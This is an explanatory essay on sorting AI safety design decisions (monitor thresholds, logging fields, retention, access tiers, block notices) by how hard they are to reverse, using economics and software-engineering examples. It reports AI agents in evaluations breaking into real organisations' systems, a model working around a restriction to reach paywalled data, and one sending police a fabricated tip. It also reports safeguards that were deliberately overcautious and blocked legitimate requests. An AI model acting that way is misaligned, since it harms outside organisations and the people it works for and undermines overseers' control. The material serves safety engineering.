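# Telling reversible from irreversible design decisions when deploying AI safety mechanisms

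## What it means for a safety decision to be hard to undo

Companies that deploy AI models add safety mechanisms, which are technical or procedural measures that prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Examples include a program that monitors the model's output, a log of past requests, and a rule about who may use which capability. Engineers have to decide how each mechanism works, usually before launch and without knowing how people will use the model. They can reverse some of these decisions within hours but can never reverse others, and the difference is easy to miss at the time.

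A monitor's alert threshold is easy to change. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads what a model does or writes and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Many monitors give each conversation a score, and the team chooses the score that triggers an alert. If the team sets it too high and the monitor misses harmful conversations, an engineer can lower it, and the new value applies within minutes.

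Suppose the same team designs the log, the stored record of requests and answers, and leaves out a field showing which conversation each request belongs to. Six months later, an investigator wants to know whether forty harmless-looking requests were steps in a single attack. The team can add the field now, but this won't recover the missing information for the past six months. For those requests, an investigator could only guess from timestamps and wording, if the log kept them.

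OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models, describes a gap of this sort in a real system. A monitor follows an AI agent through a whole piece of work, but some requests reach the model through a programming interface that attaches no persistent conversation identifier. The monitor still reads each of these requests and can send an alert. However, it cannot join them into one trajectory or automatically pause the conversation, so OpenAI loses both evidence and a way to intervene.

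### The path of a request

The mechanisms that matter here are access control, defaults, monitoring and logging. Following one request from the customer to the answer is the easiest way to see where each one operates. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's account of Astra.

1. **Access control.** The request arrives from an account, and the company decides what that account may do. OpenAI gives vetted security workers wider permissions under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. The effect is large. On a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs that demonstrate a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with the scheme's "Daybreak Blue" access.
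2. **Defaults.** A default is the setting that applies when the user or customer chooses nothing. A developer whose application serves many people can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person and leave the rest of the application alone. A developer who never gets round to it sends no identifier.
3. **Monitoring.** While Astra writes, classifiers watch its internal activity and can hold back the text during a check. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model reads those and blocks the high-risk answers. Another monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes while reasoning, for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions. That monitor runs alongside the work, so harm can happen before it steps in.
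4. **Logging.** The answer goes back to the customer, and the company keeps a record of the exchange or does not. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a policy page from the developer of the Claude models, sets a minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, on the ground that some misuse shows only across many requests. Logs also feed back into access control, because a company that sees a pattern of misuse can restrict or ban the account.

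The order is a simplification. Defaults in particular are more a property of the other three stages than a separate stage. For example, a log has a default retention window (the time before deletion), and an account has a default level of access. All four are also largely outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable, the version for general use.

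A company's own researchers also use its models, often before customers do, and run them in training and in tests. These uses need the same four mechanisms as customer requests. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For Astra, OpenAI then required monitoring of all internal work in which the model uses tools, with alerts that page a human who can stop the job, and it paused work that did not yet comply. It later built the customer-facing monitor on the internal one, so a design choice that seems to affect only researchers can end up in the product.

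### A scale of reversal cost

A decision's *reversal cost* is the work, money and time needed to restore the earlier state, plus any broken promises and remaining damage. A decision is *reversible* if the people who made it can fully restore the earlier state at small cost. It is *costly to reverse* if undoing it takes much work, a long delay or the agreement of others. It is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state at any realistic cost. The boundaries between these categories are soft because reversal cost varies by degree. Farnam Street's *Reversible and Irreversible Decisions*, an essay on a website about decision-making, also treats reversibility as a continuum and places a decision on it according to what undoing it would cost.

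Remaining damage complicates even the easy example of the monitor's threshold. The change to the threshold can be fully reversed, but if the monitor missed a conversation that helped somebody write malware while the threshold was too high, lowering it does not undo that help. How reversible the decision is therefore depends on both the setting and the damage done while it was in place. That damage is close to nothing for a monitor that catches rude language, but it may be the main concern for one that guards against help with weapons.

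Software engineers roughly rank changes by how hard they are to undo, and this ranking also works well for safety decisions. *Performance Tip of the Week #87* (Kennelly, 2024), a guide for programmers who use Google's Abseil code library, begins with feature flags, which are central switches that turn a function on or off. These are easy to undo because the system worked before the change and can go back to that state. A new API, the interface through which other programs call a piece of software, is harder to undo. While only internal teams use it, its developers can talk to every user and update their code, but after release, a substantial change may break outside users' programs. Data on disk creates a different burden because someone must be able to read the old format for as long as the data is useful, which in practice can mean forever.

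An alert threshold is easy to change back, like a feature flag, while a log format is harder to undo because it affects data already on disk. An identifier that customers attach to their requests is part of an API, so it has *dependents*, which are the people, programs and contracts that rely on a choice and that a change would disrupt.

Kennelly starts from a strong presumption that most software decisions are easy to reverse, and adds that the mere possibility of a bug does not make a decision irreversible. That seems right for performance tuning, where a cache that was the wrong size for a week has little lasting effect. The presumption is less reliable for safety mechanisms, because a week of missing logs leaves a gap in the record that remains after the logging is fixed.

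### One-way and two-way doors

Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, who compared decisions to doors in his 2015 shareholder letter. If you walk through a one-way door and dislike the other side, you "can't get back to where you were before". Bezos called these decisions Type 1 and wanted people to make them slowly, after wide consultation. He considered most decisions two-way doors, or Type 2, and wanted capable individuals or small groups to make them quickly. A later Amazon shareholder letter described a one-way door as "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to walk back through, which allows for decisions that can be reversed, but only with difficulty.

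Bezos worried mainly about excess caution. He wrote that as organizations grow, they tend to use the heavy Type 1 procedure for most decisions, including many that they could easily reverse, which leads to slowness, "unthoughtful risk aversion" and too few experiments. In safety work, the slow procedure can itself be dangerous. If changing an alert threshold takes three signatures and two weeks, a monitor known to be missing attacks will keep missing them during that time.

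Bezos gives only a footnote to the opposite mistake, making one-way decisions by the quick procedure. He found it less interesting because companies that habitually make it "go extinct before they get large", though he admitted some survivorship bias in that view. This reasoning suits a retailer, which bears most of the harm from its own bad bets. But an AI model can harm people who never dealt with the company, and the company may comfortably survive. The mistake therefore deserves more weight than Bezos gave it, because companies that make it won't reliably go out of business.

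Delaying a decision can itself be irreversible. While a team decides whether to log a field, the field goes unrecorded, and each day's data is lost for good. Logging is therefore an exception to the second half of a popular rule, which Farnam Street states as making reversible decisions as soon as possible and irreversible ones as late as possible. The cautious course is often to start recording early and delete later, as far as privacy law and customer contracts allow.

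### Path dependence and lock-in

The difficulty of reversing a decision changes after the decision is made. Economists call the reason *path dependence*, which Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* defines as the dependence of outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes, rather than simply on current conditions. For an engineer, this means that earlier choices affect which later choices are easy or possible. *Lock-in* is the strong form, in which a choice persists because it is too hard to abandon, even if people know of a better one.

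Sunk cost is the simplest reason a decision becomes hard to undo. A company that has already paid for old equipment compares its running cost with the full price of a replacement, so it keeps inferior equipment until it wears out. The need for compatibility lasts longer. None of the original railway equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in use, as Puffert points out, yet over half of the world's routes keep the track width that George Stephenson took over from horse-drawn coal carts. Railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones.

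The QWERTY keyboard, the most famous example of a choice that became hard to undo, lasted because of habit. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s, when rival layouts were also on sale. When touch typing arrived, its teachers adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. By the 1890s a manufacturer could change a machine's layout cheaply, but trained typists could not easily relearn the keys, so manufacturers built the layout typists already knew. Safety mechanisms can become hard to change for the same reason. One engineer might rewrite a monitor's alert format in a day, but hundreds of analysts at customer firms may have learned to read the old format and built their own tools around it.

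A small model by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which Puffert reproduces, shows how a temporary lead can become permanent. Users choose between two techniques, A and B. Each user gets a payoff of 10 from the technique they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the technique they choose. Someone who prefers B will still pick A once 8 + 0.1*a* exceeds 10 + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier adopters. That happens when A leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everyone picks A, regardless of preference, and its lead only grows. Before that point, a modest intervention could have changed the outcome.

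Researchers disagree about how often this leaves the world with something worse. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that the experiments supporting the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious and that its advantage was at most 2 to 6%. They also argued that people who can foresee a better outcome and coordinate will usually reach it. Puffert replies that the interesting cases are those in which nobody could foresee the payoffs. The launch of a new AI model surely resembles those cases. But the critics are right about the need for good evidence, since a default may have lasted five years because it is a good one. Showing lock-in requires identifying a better alternative that people knew about and a switching cost that kept them from adopting it.

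### Tightening and loosening

How hard a safeguard is to reverse also depends on the direction of the correction. *Tightening* a safeguard makes it catch, record or forbid more, and *loosening* it does the opposite. Loosening a safeguard that started too strict can be much easier or harder than tightening one that started too lax, because those who depend on a safeguard tend to welcome one change and resist the other.

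Anthropic released a model with strict safeguards in the summer of 2026 and then loosened them. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards were "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Some legitimate scientific and security requests would go to an older model, though the company expected this to happen less over time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff loosened the biology safeguards. They redrew the line between allowed and blocked content with advice from experts, wrote new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that with the next release, in September, medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some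 users could see roughly 60% fewer for cybersecurity.

That took real engineering work, but no customer had to consent to it. The strict start also had a downside. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Tightening met more resistance. Under the 30-day rule for logs, customers using the new models lost zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after answering. Customers objected, and by September Anthropic was offering an alternative meant to give them equivalent privacy, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The dispute might have been worse if Anthropic had also applied the rule to older models, where it left existing agreements in force. One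 company's experience over one summer is weak evidence for a general rule, but the reason for the resistance applies more widely, since people who have built on a permission lose something when it is withdrawn.

Loosening a safety mechanism can also be hard to undo. Shortening the retention window for logs may take one setting and no negotiation, but lengthening it again will not bring back the deleted logs. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loosens control even further, and no later rule can recall the copies.

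Engineers can sometimes make a safety mechanism easier to tighten by preparing the stricter version before launch. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which rejects most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests that the model normally accepts. OpenAI switches this boundary on for accounts it judges to be higher risk, which only requires changing a setting because the training is already done.

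## How to sort decisions by how hard they are to reverse

A team can sort most decisions about a safety mechanism before launch, while they are still easy to change. For each decision, the team first looks for anything that would make it hard to undo. If it finds nothing, it can decide without further analysis. Otherwise, it works out what undoing the decision would take, classifies tightening and loosening the mechanism separately by how hard each is to reverse, and sets a time to review the decision.

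Suppose a company's classifier sometimes blocks a model's answer, and its engineers have to choose what the customer's program receives instead. They could send a bare notice that the company withheld the answer, or a detailed one that also names the classifier responsible, such as biology or cybersecurity, so that the program can show its user what went wrong. Developers will probably ask for the detailed notice. The two differ by a single field in an error message, so the choice looks too small to need much thought.

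### Five sources of irreversibility

Some decisions are hard to undo because *information was never captured*. The log without a conversation field is one example. Another is deploying a classifier without a baseline. To show that the classifier reduced misuse, a team needs to know how common misuse was beforehand, and it can't measure that afterward. Deleting information later has much the same effect as never collecting it. In *Reversibility Decays*, the engineer Habibi calls data deletion the one truly irreversible decision in computing, because people could in theory rebuild everything else, and even backups of deleted data eventually expire.

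*Information released* is a counterexample to Habibi's claim, since a company can't make outsiders forget what they have learned or return every copy of a file. Published model weights are the extreme case, but the detailed block notice also releases information. An attacker can reword a request until the word "biology" disappears from the reply, which shows roughly what the classifier blocks. If the company later removes the field, the attacker can't learn more from it but still has that knowledge.

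*Behaviour trained into weights* is hard to remove because training spreads a change across billions of numbers, with no single line to delete. Developers can restore the old behaviour exactly by going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in training, but they lose everything the model learned afterwards. How much they lose depends on how much training came after the mistake.

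When a system has *dependents*, the team can usually restore the system itself but not the programs and habits that others have built around it. *Legal and contractual promises* can be hard to reverse even when the technical work is trivial. A company that has promised not to store a customer's prompts could start storing them by changing one setting, but it has no right to do so until the customer agrees or the contract ends.

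The team has to look for these sources in the whole system around a setting. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (tianpan.co) argues that reversibility is a property of the system in which an action takes effect, not of the action itself. An engineer can restore a deleted database row if the database only hides deleted rows, but not if it erases them, although the command may look the same. The block notice involves released information and dependents, and also a promise if the company's documentation guarantees the field.

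### What undoing the decision would take

Once the team has found a source, it asks five questions.

1. **Can anyone fully restore the earlier state?** Habibi recommends answering with concrete steps: which systems change, who has to take part and what data has to move. A team that can't list the steps is probably underestimating the difficulty. It should also separate restoring from compensating. A refund makes up for a wrong charge, but as tianpan.co notes, it is a new action with its own cost, and it can fail.
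2. **At what cost?** The estimate includes remaining damage as well as work. Habibi compares reversal with the original effort and suggests much more careful analysis when the ratio reaches ten to one. That is a useful alarm for a decision that took a minute to make and would take months to undo. It overreacts to small things, though, since a one-minute change that takes ten minutes to undo needs no analysis at all.
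3. **With whose consent?** Some changes need only the team that owns the mechanism. Others need a second team, a customer or a regulator, and each can refuse or simply take a long time.
4. **By what date?** Most decisions have a point after which the other answers get worse, such as general release, the first scheduled deletion of logs, the start of a training run or the signing of a contract.
5. **How would anyone notice that reversal is needed?** The team names the signal and the person who will look at it. If nobody can think of a signal, the ability to reverse may never get used.

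The answers place the decision in one of three classes: *reversible*, *costly to reverse* or *irreversible*. Each direction gets its own class, because one change can be harder to make than its opposite. Changing from the bare notice to the detailed one adds a field. Customers' programs will usually keep working if they ignore fields they don't recognise, so this loosening looks easy at first. Changing back removes a field that programs may use to decide what to show or do next, and attackers keep whatever they learned from it. Choosing the detailed notice is therefore *costly to reverse* for the software and *irreversible* for the information. If the engineers can't tell which notice is better, they should start with the bare one, because adding the detail later is easier than removing it.

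Internet protocols provide evidence that leniency is harder to reverse than strictness. Their designers long followed the principle that a program should be strict in what it sends and tolerant in what it accepts. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) describes how that tolerance turns errors into unofficial standards. If existing programs accept faulty messages, a new program that sends them works well enough, and nobody has much reason to fix it. Later programs must then accept the same faults to communicate with it. A faulty program introduced among strict ones fails at once, so its developers fix it. Both situations are stable, so early leniency can last a long time.

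The parallel is imperfect because thousands of organisations run internet protocols and none of them can change the others' systems, whereas an AI company controls its own servers and can tighten a rule for everyone at once. But most of the difficulty of reversing a decision comes from customers' software, which the company can't update.

### How a class changes with time

The number of dependents often matters more than anything else in the estimate. A simple formula for the work of reversal is

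*K* = *K*₀ + *c* · *n*

where *K*₀ is the work the company must do regardless of who uses the mechanism, *c* is the work per dependent, and *n* is the number of dependents. Suppose that removing the detailed notice takes 2 engineer-weeks on the company's own system and half a week for each customer integration. With ten integrations, *K* = 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 engineer-weeks, which one engineer could finish in under two months. With 400 integrations, it is 2 + 0.5 × 400 = 202, or about four years of one person's work. The code in question hasn't changed at all.

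Habibi had a similar experience with a public API. Within weeks of its release, his team knew that some of the naming was confusing, but by the time they had a better design ready, a few dozen developers had built on the old one. The team chose not to break their programs. The number of developers grew to hundreds and then thousands, and three years later the original structure was still there. Habibi now thinks the team should probably have broken the early programs while there were only dozens, or else treated the design as permanent from the start.

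A team can use the formula to set a better trigger for review than a calendar date. If the company can spare at most 20 engineer-weeks for a reversal, it reaches that limit at (20 − 2) / 0.5 = 36 integrations. Someone should decide before the thirty-seventh integration whether the detailed notice is worth keeping.

Counting dependents is hard because people rely on behavior that nobody promised them. Google engineers call this Hyrum's law, after their colleague Hyrum Wright. A book chapter on Abseil's website states that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system" will have somebody depending on them, regardless of the contract. The chapter's example is a hash table, which stores items in no guaranteed order. Programmers write code that relies on the order they see. Some languages shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this, but some programmers then use the shuffling as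 a source of random numbers, so removing it would break their programs.

A safeguard's observable behaviour includes the wording of its refusals, the delay before a blocked answer and the kinds of request that get through. A customer may detect refusals by searching replies for a particular apology, even if the company offers a proper error code. Adding a field to the bare notice could also break a program that expects the notice to have exactly its old length, so even that easy loosening is worth testing.

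AI models have many more behaviours of this kind than ordinary software, because every prompt relies partly on the model's default behaviour. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) measures how model updates affect such behaviour, using three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most requirements stayed stable or improved, but accuracy fell in 22.9% of cases. For unstated requirements, accuracy fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One small update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. The exact rates have surely changed since these 2024 models, but customers still rely on model behaviour they never asked for.

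Providers can affect these dependents without changing the official interface. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change weights and safety policies behind the same API address. Customers then see more refusals of requests that used to work, or output that their programs can no longer read. An engineer who classes a safety-policy change as reversible because "the API stays the same" has overlooked the dependents that the documentation doesn't cover.

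Deliberate interruptions can reveal hidden dependents. Kennelly describes how Google used to take Chubby, an internal service, offline on purpose when it had been more reliable than promised. Teams that had assumed it would never fail discovered their dependence on it in a controlled setting, and engineers could end the interruption at once if it caused trouble. A company that may want to remove a field could likewise leave it out for an hour and see which customers' programs fail, but it shouldn't interrupt the safeguard itself this way.

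The blogger fffej argues in *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you* that decisions only get harder to reverse over time. He compares reversibility to a financial option whose exercise price "only ever goes up". In his example, a team picks a feature-flag system and records that replacing it would take a couple of days. Then product managers start using it to control who gets which features, data scientists run experiments on it, and a dashboard reads from it. The system around the code is now harder to replace, even though the code itself is as easy to replace as before.

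Both *c* and *n* can fall, so that overstates a good point. Customers leave or move to newer versions. Google's engineers learned from a painful compiler upgrade in 2006, their first in about five years, that frequent changes make later ones easier, because code that has survived several upgrades depends less on quirks of the old version. Google also found that a dedicated group of experts could move all internal users to a new system with less work than if each team moved itself. *K* should still include all the work, no matter who does it. A company that leaves migration to its customers may see only *K*₀ in its own budget and wrongly conclude that reversal takes little work.

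AI also reduces the work per dependent. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google*, Ziftci, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 39 migrations in which a language model generated about three quarters of the code changes. The developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. Halving *c* in the block-notice example would reduce the work for 400 integrations from 202 engineer-weeks to 102. Models have improved much since then, so they probably save more time on rewriting now. But as *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) points out, migration also includes finding the places to change, reviewing the changes and rolling them out. Google could also edit all of this code itself, while no AI company can edit all of its customers' programs.

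Age alone may not make a decision much harder to reverse. The Abseil chapter repeats a common belief that problems take less effort to fix when engineers find them early. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested a version of this belief on 171 software projects and found no consistent or substantial rise in effort when developers resolved issues in a later phase. The study covered defects inside projects, not public interfaces with outside users, so its result doesn't contradict Habibi's experience. It suggests watching what accumulates around a decision, such as dependents, stored data and further training, instead of assuming that every old decision is hard to reverse.

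### What the ability to reverse is worth

A reversible design usually costs more to build, so a team needs some idea of how much extra to pay for it. Economists worked out the principle for decisions about wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates a model that Fisher and Kenneth Arrow published in 1974, the same year Claude Henry published a similar one. In the model, a planner can develop a piece of land now, which is permanent, or preserve it and choose again in a second period. The value of the wild land is uncertain at first but will be known by the second period.

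Let *B*(0) be the later benefit if the land stays wild, and *B*(1) the later benefit if somebody develops it. A planner who keeps the choice open will learn both values and take the larger, which on average gives E[max(*B*(0), *B*(1))]. A planner who settles the matter in advance can only take the option with the better average, max(E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]). *Option value* is the difference:

E[max(*B*(0), *B*(1))] − max(E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)])

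Quasi-option value is never negative, because choosing with more knowledge can't do worse on average than choosing with less. It is zero if nothing learned later could change the choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest. Preserving the forest throughout yields either 320 or 60, depending on what people discover about it, while preserving it at first and then developing it yields 140. Someone who waits for the discovery before deciding whether to develop gets 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one. Someone who has already committed to preservation gets only 60 in the bad case.

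Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to firms. A firm that builds a factory now gives up the chance to wait and see what its product will sell for, so the investment has to earn enough to make up for that lost chance as well as its cost. Fisher shows that this option value has the same mathematical form as the environmental one. Traeger (2014) draws a finer distinction between them in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The environmental version measures the value of learning if the land stays wild, and the Dixit–Pindyck version measures the net value of preserving it when learning is possible. This distinction hardly matters for sorting safety decisions. More important is Fisher's observation that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime.

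Suppose a team is choosing between two designs for a safeguard. The fixed design is cheaper to build, but if the safeguard proves inadequate, the company loses 20, in whatever unit it uses for costs. The switchable design costs 3 more to build, and replacing the safeguard then costs only 2. The team puts the chance of inadequacy at 0.3. Leaving out the building costs that both designs share, the expected costs are:

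- fixed: 0.3 × 20 = 6
- switchable: 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6

The switchable design is clearly better. The two designs would be equally good if the probability of inadequacy, *p*, satisfied 3 + 2*p* = 20*p*, which gives *p* = 3/18, or about 0.17. If the team thinks inadequacy is less likely than that, it should build the fixed design and save the money.

The figure of 3.6 is correct only if somebody always notices the problem in time to switch. If they notice in only half of the bad cases, the company pays 2 in those cases and the full 20 in the rest. The expected cost becomes 3 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20) = 6.3, slightly worse than the fixed design.

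| Chance of noticing inadequacy | Switchable design | Fixed design |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 | 6 |
| 75% | 4.95 | 6 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 6 |
| 0% | 9 | 6 |

The switchable design is better only if the chance of inadequacy multiplied by the chance of noticing it exceeds about 0.17. With a 0.3 chance of inadequacy, the team has to notice it at least 56% of the time. Reversibility is worth little if the team is unlikely to notice inadequacy, so it may make sense to spend money on detection first. Raising the chance of noticing from 50% to 75% saves 1.35 in this example, which is what the team could reasonably pay for a better test or a regular review of missed cases.

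If the replacement has no drawbacks of its own, such as blocking much more legitimate work, the team could also switch to it on the first day without waiting for evidence, for a total of 3 + 2 = 5. Waiting gives a lower total only if the team has more than about a 74% chance of noticing that the original mechanism is inadequate. If the team is certain to notice, the total for waiting is 3.6.

### Objections to sorting

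Sorting a decision with none of the five sources takes about a minute and may even save time. Habibi has seen teams spend months comparing databases for services that they could have rewritten in two weeks. Only decisions with at least one of the sources need the full set of questions, and for those a day's delay usually does little harm compared with a mistake. If a safeguard is failing right now, an engineer should fix it first and classify the change afterwards.

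The probabilities are guesses. Nobody can say whether a new safeguard has a 0.3 or a 0.2 chance of proving inadequate, but if detection is good, both figures are above the break-even point of 0.17 and lead to the same choice. The size of the loss deserves more discussion than the exact probability. If the loss is 10 instead of 20, the break-even probability rises to 0.375 and the fixed design is better at 0.3. If the loss is 100, the break-even point falls to about 0.03, and almost any doubt about the safeguard justifies the switchable design. The OECD chapter mentions a study of Costa Rican forests that reached a similar conclusion. It found that option value favoured more conservation, but mattered considerably less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly.

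A more serious objection, from within economics, is that option value can be a reason to delay a safeguard as well as a reason to add one. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility in environmental policy. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a policy also commits money to equipment, and that money can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, which is a reason to wait.

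In Pindyck's basic model, society should act when the harm from pollution reaches a certain threshold, and uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1). Here γ is a number above 1 that shrinks as uncertainty grows, so more uncertainty means later action. At γ = 2, the harm must be twice as large as it would need to be without uncertainty, and at γ = 1.5 three times as large. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the same tension between avoiding permanent harm and avoiding wasted investment. According to Pindyck's summary, Kolstad finds that uncertainty with learning favours lower emissions now if the policy involves no sunk cost, but could favour either higher or lower emissions if part of the cost is sunk.

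Both adding a safeguard and leaving it out can be hard to reverse. A company may build a review team, lose customers and spend months on a classifier it turns out not to need, while the harm from a missing safeguard may be permanent. In these economic models, the case for waiting depends on the company being unable to recover its costs. If it can switch a safeguard off and recover most of what it spent, that case is much weaker, which is a good reason to adopt easily removable safeguards early, even on weak evidence. For an expensive safeguard that the company can't easily abandon, the models don't settle the question, and the team has to compare the likely harm with the likely waste.

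A pilot is often better than either waiting or committing to full deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy an AI system fully, try it on a small scale, or wait while the technology improves. Greater uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and piloting, and a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the knowledge it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. The model is about business value, so it assumes the firm loses nothing by waiting except what it would have learned. But if a company has already released an AI model and is waiting to add a safeguard, harm can occur in the meantime. The case for a pilot over waiting is then stronger than in Tewari's model, as long as the pilot covers the requests that could do the most harm.

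### Common misclassifications

The easiest mistake is to call a decision reversible because its setting can be switched back. Suppose a company wants to store less customer data. An engineer adds a feature flag that makes the system keep short summaries instead of full prompts, and turning it on also deletes the old prompts. The change is recorded as "reversible, controlled by a flag". Three weeks later, an investigator needs the full text. Turning the flag off makes the system store full prompts again, but it can't restore the deleted ones. A separate switch for the deletion would have helped, because the company could have tried the summaries for a few weeks before deleting anything.

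New data can also make a change hard to reverse. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a program that starts compressing the data it saves. The old version can't read compressed files, so once the program has written some, engineers can't simply return to that version. Amazon makes such changes in two phases. Engineers first install a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. After a few days without trouble, they install a version that writes the new format. They can undo either phase by going back one version, but they can't go back two versions at once. A safety team could change the format of its alerts in the same way.

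Changing a single number can also be hard to reverse. In another AWS example, servers exchange a signal every five seconds to show that they are still running, and an engineer changes the interval to ten. During the rollout, servers with the old setting receive no signal for more than five seconds, treat the others as failed and close the connection. Rolling the change back causes the same problem. A team that treats numerical settings as reversible by default should make an exception for any number that two systems have to agree on.

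Some teams treat a decision as reversible when they can only compensate for the harm it causes. If a monitor suspends a customer's account by mistake, staff can reinstate it within minutes, but the customer's own service will have been down in the meantime, and its users will have noticed. The company can turn off automatic suspension, but it can't undo that damage. The team should classify the setting separately from the suspensions it permits, and perhaps require a person to approve suspensions of accounts that many people rely on.

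Habibi also describes decisions that an organisation could reverse with reasonable effort but never does, such as "temporary" solutions that have run for three years. They persist because somebody would have to admit the mistake and do the work, while the harm is spread thinly over many people. With a safeguard, most of that harm may fall on people outside the company, who have no say in its priorities. A team that calls a decision reversible should therefore be able to name the person who would reverse it and the evidence that would prompt them to. If it can't, "costly to reverse" is the more accurate class, even if the technical work would take only an afternoon.

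## Logging: what to record and how long to keep it

If engineers can't decide whether a field is worth logging, they should normally start recording it with a short retention window and review the choice a few weeks later, because a company can usually delete stored logs but can't go back and record past events.

Teams deploying a safety mechanism need to decide which systems write to the log, which fields each record holds, where the records go and who can alter them, and how long to keep them. It makes sense to decide these in that order, because a long retention period doesn't help if a system never logged anything.

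### Which systems to cover

Internal tests are worth logging as well as customer traffic, since several of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 happened in their own tests. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began looking for anything similar in its cybersecurity evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day, staff had found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, the earliest dating from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic generally stores transcripts of its benchmark evaluations, and without them it would have had very little to search.

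Anthropic explained in September that its July search had missed an incident because the AI agents it used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the overlooked set. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July, including training environments, evaluations unrelated to security and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Anthropic could correct the first search because it still had the transcripts.

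Routine internal tasks need logs too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists milder misbehaviour, such as working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee, or submitting a sensitive form on a real website. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes one such submission. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The department's system treated the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. An engineer planning what to log could easily have left out this kind of task, since it had no customers and tested no dangerous capability.

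Sometimes another organisation runs the model. One outside partner built all four evaluations in which Claude got into real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing. The contract for such work should settle who keeps the logs, which fields they include and how quickly the AI company can get them, because a partner can't supply records it has deleted.

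Logging also needs its own switch, so that turning off a safeguard doesn't turn off logging too. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but Anthropic still had transcripts to search. Engineers sometimes have good reasons to turn off a safeguard, such as testing what a model can do, but those reasons seldom justify turning off logging.

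A company can find systems it forgot to log by comparing its logs with a record kept for another purpose. The bill for computing time works well. Any job that ran the model but left no transcript is a gap in the logs, and the bill shows which team to ask.

### Which fields to capture

The Hugging Face break-in shows how a missing log field can make an incident harder to reconstruct. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done between July 7 and July 13. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Each transcript gave approximate start and end times for the whole run, but no times for individual actions.

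OpenAI told the investigators that reconstructing the exact times of the agents' actions was not feasible within the limits of time and computing power. METR therefore estimated them, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that METR could check its method. METR considers the method reasonably well validated, though it warns that its charts may contain small errors. The estimates are good enough to show which day the agents turned to Hugging Face, but they may not show which of two agents acted first if both acted within seconds of each other.

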